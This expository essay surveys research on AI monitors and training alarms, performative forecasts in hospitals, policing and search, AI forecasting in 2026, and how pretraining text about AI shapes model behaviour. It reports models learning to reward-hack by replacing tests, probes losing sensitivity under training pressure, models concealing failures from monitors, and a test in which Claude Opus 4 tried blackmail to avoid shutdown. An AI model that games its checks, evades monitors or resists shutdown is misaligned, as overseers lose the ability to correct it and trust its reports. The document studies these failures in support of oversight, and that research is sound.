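### Three ways to train on an alarm

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared ways of using alarms in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. They deliberately included a loophole that let a program replace the tests with its own, so a wrong program could earn all 3.5 points. Earning reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.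 Without a monitor, the model learned to exploit the loophole in all ten training runs.

At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. Training made an attempt more likely if it scored above the average for its problem, and less likely if it scored below. The researchers tried lowering an attempt's score in proportion to the monitor's score, lowering it by a fixed amount if the monitor's score passed a threshold, and dropping flagged attempts so that the model learned nothing from them.

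The table shows each arrangement applied to four invented attempts at one problem, with a maximum penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.5. The last four columns show each attempt's reward minus the group's average, before the algorithm rescales the difference. A positive number means that training makes that kind of attempt more likely.

| Attempt | Reward | Monitor's score | Alarm only logged | Proportional penalty | Penalty above threshold | Flagged attempt dropped |
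|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, replaces the tests | 3.5 | 0.6 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Honest and correct | 3.5 | 0.2 | +1.5 | +1.8 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Honest but wrong (two attempts) | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.75 | −1 |

The proportional penalty applies to every attempt, but here it still leaves the hack with a positive number. The threshold turns the same score of 0.6 into a full penalty. If the hack is dropped, training neither reinforces nor discourages it. When Wong and colleagues dropped every true hack, using perfect labels instead of a monitor, four runs in ten still learned to hack. Training kept reinforcing attempts that had replaced the tests but didn't meet the definition of a hack, for example because the program was also correct.

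### How much of the reward should come from the monitor

The study used two kinds of real monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The team had trained it on examples of deception and similar behaviour from other settings. The other was a judge, a larger language model that read the problem and the program and gave a score from 0 to 10.

To compare setups, the team defined monitor reward dominance as the size of the monitor's penalty relative to the other rewards, averaged over the first 20 training steps:

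average of |monitor penalty| / (|compiling reward| + |correctness reward|).

If every early attempt compiles and a fifth are correct, the other rewards average 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1. A penalty of 3 on 5 percent of attempts averages 0.15, so the dominance is about 0.14. Doubling the penalty and flagging 10 percent of attempts raises it to about 0.55. The model has barely begun to hack in these steps, so most of the penalties presumably fall on honest attempts, and high dominance partly reflects false alarms.

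The team varied the arrangement, penalty size and threshold, and ran each setup ten times. Setups with higher dominance had fewer runs that ended in hacking, with a correlation of about −0.65. This count includes runs that degenerated, where the model's rate of correct answers fell below half its original level. The model learned to hack despite light or infrequent penalties.

Heavy penalties have a different cost, because training pressure can make a monitor less informative. Wong and colleagues measured this in probes as representation drift: the probe's score when it reads the trained model's activity, minus its score when it reads the original model's. Negative drift means that the probe's scores have fallen. Dominance and drift had a correlation of about −0.24, so heavier penalties tended to go with larger falls. Squaring the two correlations shows how different they are in strength.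 Dominance accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in hacking but only about 6 percent of the variation in drift. (The paper also gives −0.24 as the average drift in one set of runs, which is a separate measurement.)

Dropping flagged attempts eliminated the drift in probes, but models still learned to hack. It brought no benefit with judges. When the team used a proportional penalty at double weight, 40 percent of runs degenerated.

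One run had no reward hacking, and by the end the probe was raising almost no alarms. But when the team tested the probe on a separate collection of known hacks, it caught 48 percent, down from 89 percent before training. A developer could not have detected this drop from the alarm log alone.

Monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted which ones would work. The team simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time and made errors at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Under the 90 percent monitor, a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earned about 1.25. Because the errors were random, they had no pattern that the model could learn to exploit.

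Wong and colleagues then combined lower thresholds and easier problems with one of two changes: they either used a stronger judge or dropped attempts that a probe flagged. In a medical chat task, where the loophole rewarded agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, this reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task that over-rewarded detail, the improved judge sharply reduced invented facts, but the improved probe helped only a little. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about in advance. Developers who choose a monitor by such results are also selecting it for its effect on the trained model, as they can with reward models.

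### Choosing models without a gradient

A monitor can influence which model people use even if its alarms are never used in training, because developers can use its readings to choose among the checkpoints saved along the way. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) measured how closely the similarities between items in each checkpoint's internal representations matched the similarities people see. The researchers used this measure to help choose the checkpoint in one arm of the experiment, but in another they only logged it and chose by a different score.

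Using a test to reject misaligned models may be much safer than training models to pass it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which one training idea in ten produces an aligned model, meaning roughly one that pursues what its developers intend. The test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random until one passes will end up with an aligned model half the time, after five or six attempts on average. If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, and models can easily learn to pass it without being aligned, almost every model will pass and the chance of alignment will probably stay near 10 percent.

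The essay concedes that its numbers may be optimistic. If only 1 percent of models are aligned, and these are twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance that the chosen model is aligned to about 2 percent. Developers also tend to use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes selection a little more like training. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, copying the best performers found strategies that gradient descent had missed, which is a reason for caution here.

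A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general lesson using the same rule of probability. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test, multiplied by how much more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test may make the multiplier uninformative but improve the starting odds. Suppose that using the test early in training, before a model can fake the right answer, made 60 percent of models aligned. Even if every finished model then passed, the developer would do better than the 50 percent from selection. The reply also notes that training ideas are not independent, since they often come from the same people and share the same blind spots, so each failure is evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than they looked. Neither essay measures real models, so the size of these effects is unknown, but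 the two uses seem to me to differ only in degree.

*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) argues that when software scores and selects training examples, it also determines how often the resulting model refuses requests or flatters users, even if developers use it only to make training more efficient.

Reports of failures can also determine when people get to use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It turned those failures into new tests, changed the model, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Using past failures as targets for improvement can weaken the new tests as evidence, although OpenAI found that improving on them also led to safer behaviour in real use.

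### Training models to stay monitorable

Some developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. This works only if the reasoning contains the information the monitor needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to write more informative reasoning without using any monitor's verdicts.

The method samples several responses to the same prompt, each with reasoning and an answer. It rewards reasoning that makes its own answer more probable than the other samples' reasoning does. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), about 0.83, divided by the answer's length. If the answer is equally probable after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning revealed nothing about it. A second term penalizes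 the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from developing a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on a 120-billion-parameter model that they had first trained to reason more briefly. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability, as rated by another language model, and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the lost monitorability. They also tried it on a smaller model that had learned to conceal failures from a monitor. The share of hacks that a monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning.

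In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a teacher model sees extra guidance and writes example reasoning for a student model that does not see the guidance. The researchers also chose the checkpoint without using the monitors. They picked the one that best predicted a fixed set of the teacher's responses, and only then evaluated it with three monitors.

### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

When an alarm blocks actions, its errors have immediate effects. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful actions (its recall) and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

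| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and blocks 90 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the actions it blocks are harmful. The monitor isn't unusually bad, but harmful actions are so rare that 1 percent of the harmless ones far outnumber them. If 10,000 of the million actions were harmful, the same monitor would block 9,000 harmful actions and 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly half of the actions it blocked would be harmful.

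The system in Anthropic's branch-deletion example reduces false alarms with a second check. A quick classifier flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions in the company's own traffic and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower classifier then rechecked the flagged actions. Together they blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions but missed 17 percent of dangerous ones. At those rates, the second check would release about 81,000 harmless actions from the million above and let about 10 more harmful ones through. The miss rates are rough, since Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test.

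The harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens next. In Anthropic's system, a blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and a person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each block ended the session, even a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent would make long tasks impractical.

### Who makes the decision

The monitor in the example produces scores, and a person chose the score at which an action is blocked. That person accepted about 111 mistaken blocks for each harmful action stopped, perhaps without working out the number. The choice of threshold can matter a lot. Lowering the threshold on Wong and colleagues' probe from 0.85 to 0.29 raised the share of hacks it caught from 13 to 88 percent, but also raised the share of honest programs it flagged from 0.8 to almost 40 percent.

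Developers are increasingly giving software the job of deciding how to respond to alarms, which a person would otherwise do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need approval. The reviewing agent approves 713 and denies 7, and only 3 of those denials lead the coding agent to stop and ask the user. In its documentation, OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The formal permissions do stay the same, but a person who would have made 720 decisions now makes 3. People still decide what the reviewer's policy forbids and whether to turn the reviewer on.

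When a person reviews each alarm, they may simply go along with the software, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure errors of commission, which is to count how often people who were right at first change their minds after seeing wrong advice.

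The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated suggestions, and four did not. All four involved experts doing tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little at stake.

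False alarms can lead reviewers to dismiss real ones. If fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, a reviewer who dismisses all of them will be right more than 99 percent of the time but will let every harmful action through. Permission prompts, which interrupt users whether or not anything looks wrong, seem to encourage the habit of approving everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found that users approved 97 percent of these prompts. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6 percent rejected it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

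Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own work, the situation in which the survey found people least careful. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an engineer would guard a company's database, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. The decline in care over a session is harder to explain by these limitations, since the same kind of tester was more careful at the start.

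Asking people to decide before they see the software's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. Asking them fewer and larger questions may also help. Anthropic's users rejected 3 percent of requests to run individual commands, but 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that the users had read the plans.

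## Measured effects of forecasts on people, institutions and later models

To measure how people respond to a forecast, researchers need to know what would have happened after a different one. A hospital or police force normally records only the forecast it received and the outcome that followed, and in medicine those records can make a harmful model look good.

### A hospital model that does harm and stays accurate

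van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the side-effects are severe. It keeps the treatment for the patients who are likely to live longest, and a model predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model rates them lower and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating exactly the wrong people.

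Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, and that the hospital used to treat everyone.

| Tumour | Model's forecast of survival | Survivors when all were treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 0.4 | 40 | 20 |

The policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months, yet the model's scores improve. Medical researchers often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The average Brier penalty falls from 0.24 to 0.22 because deaths in the untreated group have become easier to predict. Nobody at the hospital intended this, but the arithmetic is the same as for the newspaper editor who scores better by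 making bank runs more likely.

A calibration check, which compares each forecast with how often the event happened, would flag a problem here because the model predicted a 0.4 probability of survival for a group in which only 20 percent survived. But if the hospital then refits the model, the forecast becomes 0.2, the policy stays the same, and the model appears perfectly calibrated in every later check.

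van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have improved treatment decisions. The forecasts match the old survival rates and also the new ones, so the two sets of rates must be equal. Either the hospital treats the same people as before, or it changed the treatment only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model can therefore look worse after deployment, like the readmission model whose high-risk patients stayed well because of the extra care.

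This work is theory and simulation, with no patient data. The simulations suggest that the problem can arise without unusual treatment effects, and in some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients were harmed. Doctors do use forecasts in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to a random subset of care-givers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients. They found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring mostly concerns predictive performance, and the model in this example would pass such checks.

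### Police records that follow the patrols

A forecast can also distort the records without changing the events it predicts. Police may send officers where software predicts crime from past records, and those officers then record the crimes they find there. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar case in lending, where a bank's records come to include only the loans its earlier model led it to approve.

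Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled how predictive policing software can skew the crime records it learns from in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In a simple version, software sends a patrol to one of two districts, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of recorded crimes. Officers find a crime on 60 percent of visits to district A and 50 percent of visits to district B, and each find adds one crime to that district's record. B's share of the records drifts towards zero, because A gets more visits as well as more finds per visit. If the software learned the true rates, B's share would be about 45 percent. If the two rates are equal, the shares settle at levels set by chance in the early visits.

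The drift can be slow. If both districts start with 100 records, B's share falls to about 32 percent by the time A has 10,000, which takes roughly 25,600 visits. A large force might make that many in a year, but a small one could take decades.

The remedy is to give each crime officers find less weight in places they visit often. With two districts, the software can keep a crime found in A with a probability equal to B's share of the records, and a crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. This offsets the effect of the extra visits, and B's share settles at 45 percent. Ensign and colleagues also found that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback but don't remove it.

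The model shows why a department could misread its own data, but it doesn't measure how much any real department has done so. It also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevented crime in A, the forecast would partly prevent what it predicted, and the records would understate how dangerous A would be without patrols.

### Voters and students

Election forecasts are easier to test, since researchers can show different forecasts to different people. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) compared forecasts of a candidate's share of the vote with forecasts of her chance of winning the same race. A candidate expected to get 52 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of two points, has about an 84 percent chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain about the result, and many were confused about what the number meant.

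In an online game with real money, players could pay to vote for their side, and forecasts of a lopsided race reduced voting. In survey data from the 2016 presidential election, people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report having voted, although people who don't plan to vote may also take less notice of how close a race is. The game is better evidence of cause and effect, but paying a small sum online is very different from queuing at a polling station.

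A forecast can change who wins only if it discourages one side's voters more than the other's. If a candidate has 52 percent support, her supporters' turnout has to fall about 8 percent relative to her opponent's before she loses. With 50.5 percent support, a relative fall of 2 percent is enough. An effect too small to matter in most elections could therefore decide a very close one. Westwood and colleagues raise the possibility that this happened in Hillary Clinton's 2016 defeat, but their data can't show whether it did.

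The best evidence on long-term institutional use of forecasts comes from Wisconsin, where public schools use an early-warning system to identify students at risk of dropping out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of data. Students just above and just below the cutoff for a risk label are almost alike, so a difference in their graduation rates can be attributed to the label and the school's response to it.

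The system ranked students accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the analysis could not rule out that it had no effect. When schools do little in response to a forecast, their response has little effect on its accuracy. In the invented school described earlier, extra help raised a student's chance of graduating from 0.4 to 0.7, and even the best forecast was off by ten percentage points. If the help had raised it only from 0.48 to 0.52, a forecast of 0.5 would have been off by two points.

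Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also argue that schools could target help just as efficiently by looking at a student's school and district, without individual scores. Dropping out in Wisconsin depends so heavily on those surroundings that a better forecast for each student would add little.

### Performative power and the order of search results

Schools receive a forecast and decide what to do with it. A large online platform can put its predictions directly into effect, since a search engine's guess about which page you want determines what you see first. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of this kind of influence in *Performative Power*. For a platform that can choose any action f from a set F, it is

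P = the maximum over f in F of the average, over users, of dist(z, z_f),

where z is a user's data as things stand, z_f is what the data would be if the platform took action f, and dist is some measure of the difference. Suppose a search engine has two available changes. Swapping the top two results would alter what people click in 12 searches out of 100, and hiding the top result would alter it in 30. If dist counts a changed click as 1, the engine's performative power over those searches is 0.30. The measure says how far a firm could move people if it chose to, whether or not it ever does.

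*An Engine, Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how the position of online search results affects what people click. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results in the background, so the researchers could compare clicks on the same kinds of result in different positions without help from the search company. Over tens of thousands of clicks, results that Google had ranked first lost more than a third of their clicks when the extension moved them down one place.

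That is a large response to a very small change in a report, far larger than anything the Wisconsin study found. Searchers can follow a ranking with no effort, but a school has to find staff and money before a risk score changes anything. The experiment tested only a few rearrangements, so a search engine that could try them all might have more power than the experiment measured. But people who install a research extension may not search like everyone else, and a lost click doesn't show that anyone bought a different product or changed their mind.

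### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Until recently, few people had a reason to act on an AI's forecast of world events. AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares them with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports that by October the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. Someone who always said 50 percent would score 50, and someone who gave a 68.9 percent chance to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9. Harford cautions that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and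 the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

The forecasting site Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against a team of ten professional forecasters, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
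|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so most bots are much worse than the best ones.

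*AI forecasting in 2026* records that one of Metaculus's own bots finished 37th in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. A year later, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) found AI agents in five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes such agents. AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, and AFP reported in October that no AI had won it before.

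Many people use AI forecasting systems, but the available examples don't show how many read the forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities and reasoning from three AI companies alongside those of human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes traders who use AI forecasters to bet on prediction markets, one of whom said he had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. It also describes an $8 query about whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system returned an estimate of 7 percent in five minutes, with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Hiring a team of human superforecasters might have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

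### Could a trusted forecaster coordinate its readers?

Cheap forecasts could have effects that expensive ones never did, because many more people can consult them before acting. Astral Codex Ten expects businesses and their investors to ask AI forecasters how much a new product will earn. It sees an advantage in an AI forecaster being a standard, branded product that everyone can use, cite and trust. But many people would then be acting on the same number.

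Suppose that a bank's risk of a run rises by half as much as the forecast does. If ten newspapers each have a tenth of the readers, and their forecasts are independently off by about ten points, the errors partly cancel. The average forecast is off by about three points, which shifts the risk of a run by about 1.6 points. If all the readers use one equally accurate forecaster, its ten-point error reaches everyone and shifts the risk by five points. Depositors who know that the others have seen the same forecast may also react to it more strongly, since each wants to withdraw first.

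This argument is untested, since no study has measured such coordination by AI forecasters. Similar answers from two systems, like the 7 and 8.8 percent above, could mean that the systems share their errors or that both are about right. People may also ignore the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's author asked AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, a cause in which his movement had invested heavily. One system gave it a 1 percent chance and another 2.2 percent. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and he didn't give up hope. If the movement's donors had believed these forecasts and stopped donating, the forecasts would have become more accurate.

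Harford worries about who controls the forecasts. He writes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that he isn't wholly reassured by accurate forecasting systems in the hands of the world's most powerful companies. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that nobody can be certain where a person will be tomorrow without forcing that person to be there. He also thinks that institutions may lose something even if the forecasts are honest. A planning exercise gets experts and decision-makers to think through several possible futures together, which buying a forecast for $8 doesn't do.

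The economist Robert Shiller has made a related argument about forecasts by AI executives. In a June 2026 essay for *The New York Times*, he warned that when millions of people make decisions based on negative expectations, "fear can actually help birth the reality". Workers who expect to lose their jobs spend less, so businesses sell less and hire fewer people. Roytburg (2026), in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling*, reports Shiller's argument that the 1929 stock market crash could not itself have caused the Great Depression, because only about 2 percent of American households owned stock. Shiller attributes the depth of the slump to a collapse in spending by people who were suddenly unsure of their incomes.

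In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. When Shiller wrote, the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations among the jobs most exposed to AI. These findings fit his view that fear of job losses has grown faster than AI's actual effects, but they don't show that the fear has caused anyone to lose a job. He admits that the job market has slowed for many reasons.

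A study he cites comes closer to a test. It found that a radio address by President Franklin Roosevelt in 1935 raised spending more in cities where more people could hear it. Comparing cities helps separate the effect of the speech from everything else happening in the economy. A similar study of AI would need to compare places that differ in how much residents hear about job losses but not in how much AI their employers use.

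### Writing about AI that trains later AI

A forecast about AI can influence the systems it describes even if nobody decides to act on it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including predictions, research papers and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A later model might learn from these texts how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is roughly one that acts against its developers' intentions.

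*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and changed only what the text contained about AI. One model received ordinary text. For another, a filter removed most discussion of AI, flagging about 9 percent of the documents. Two more received ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One of these two models was given documents in which AIs behaved badly under pressure, and the other was given documents in which they behaved well.

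The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. There were roughly 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind for each scenario drawn from articles, and none for the scenarios drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

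| Text about AI | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that gloomy writing makes models worse is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Adding documents that showed AI behaving badly raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent on the scenarios those documents covered, and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50 percent, so the rise might mean only that the model lost a slight preference for the aligned action. Removing discussion of AI had a bigger effect, but the filter also took out neutral and favourable discussion. Adding documents that showed good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover.

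Developers normally follow this stage with post-training, in which a model learns to act as an assistant. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added text showing good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with added text showing bad behaviour also chose it less often than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later.

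Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2 percent, close to the 13.2 percent from including them throughout. The models trained with added good behaviour scored two to four points lower on average on tests of general ability. Each condition was a single training run, and the misalignment rates come from choices between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

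OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a later test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, there was no consistent difference between the copies trained on good and bad examples. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

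Those results bear on Anthropic's explanation for a blackmail attempt by Claude Opus 4 in a test. The model played an assistant at a fictional company, found out that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair, and wrote a message to blackmail him. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that the company traced this behaviour to science fiction in the training data. If so, more stories about bad AIs should make blackmail more likely. In OpenAI's version of the test, the copy trained on good examples behaved best, but the copy trained on bad examples was no worse than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the issue more salient to a model and help later training improve its behaviour. OpenAI used different models and documents, so its result doesn't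 refute Anthropic's explanation, but it is evidence against a simple rule that models imitate whatever AIs they read about.

Later training can also override the effect of documents a model was trained on. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world of trading ships to avoid interference from ordinary text. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, or about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship, in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. That figure fell to 13 percent when the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favour profit over the charter. Changing the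 same number to favour the charter cut a profit-trained model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 percent.

The documents' effect also depended on the method of later training. In a smaller model, reading about the charter raised charter-following choices by 34 percent after training on examples, but by only 8 percent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Some models that wrote out their reasoning quoted the charter but still chose profit. When asked about the charter in conversation, the model that followed it 13 percent of the time endorsed it about as readily as the model that followed it 90 percent of the time.

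## When influence amounts to agency

Search rankings, risk scores and stories about AI can all change what people or models do, but nobody would call a story an agent, because the word usually implies acting to bring about a result. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what that requires, so the same forecaster or monitor can count as an agent under one test but not another. Anyone who wants to build a predictor that isn't an agent has to decide which of these tests it should fail.

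### Influence, adaptation and selection

Under the loosest test, a system is an agent if its output changes anything. A coin would qualify if a newspaper printed the result of a toss as a forecast and this caused a bank run. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops water as well as a valve would, but it would still be there if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is different, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

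Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects on the world. Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of an icy row of three. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left 10 percent. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.3. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that had learned of the change would choose left.

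Further experiments show that the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice. And if its choice no longer affected its position, it would have no reason to respond to the cheese either.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how much of its history the test includes. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning a frozen policy usually isn't an agent, but the process that trained it is.

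Kenton and colleagues propose adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, but a forecaster has to adapt to its own effects just to stay correct. Suppose readers become calmer, so that the risk of a bank run after a forecast of q falls from 0.3 + 0.5q to 0.2 + 0.5q. The newspaper that refits its forecast every season will move from 0.6 to 0.4, the new fixed point. The rival that keeps whichever version scores best will move from 1 to 0, because the expected Brier penalty is now 0.2 + 0.1q, which is lowest at q = 0. Both adapt to a change in their own influence, but the first does so only because the correct number has changed.

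The two newspapers differ in whether they were selected for the effects of their reports. A system passes this test if it has its present form because of what its reports, or those of earlier versions, caused. The rival's forecast of 1 survived because it made runs easier to predict, whereas the first newspaper's training did not reward that effect. The system doesn't need foresight, so even a crude formula can pass.

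The test can also miss cases of agency. An analyst who bets against a bank and then publishes a false forecast to start a run is plainly acting for a result, but has no history of being selected for doing so. If a programmer happened to write the rival's winning formula on the first try, it would cause the same runs without any history of selection.

### Describing a system by its goals

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", whether a system is an agent depends on its behaviour rather than its history. As Kenton and colleagues summarize it, a system is an agent if people can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve something. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, likewise takes agency to mean acting as if trying to push the world in a particular direction.

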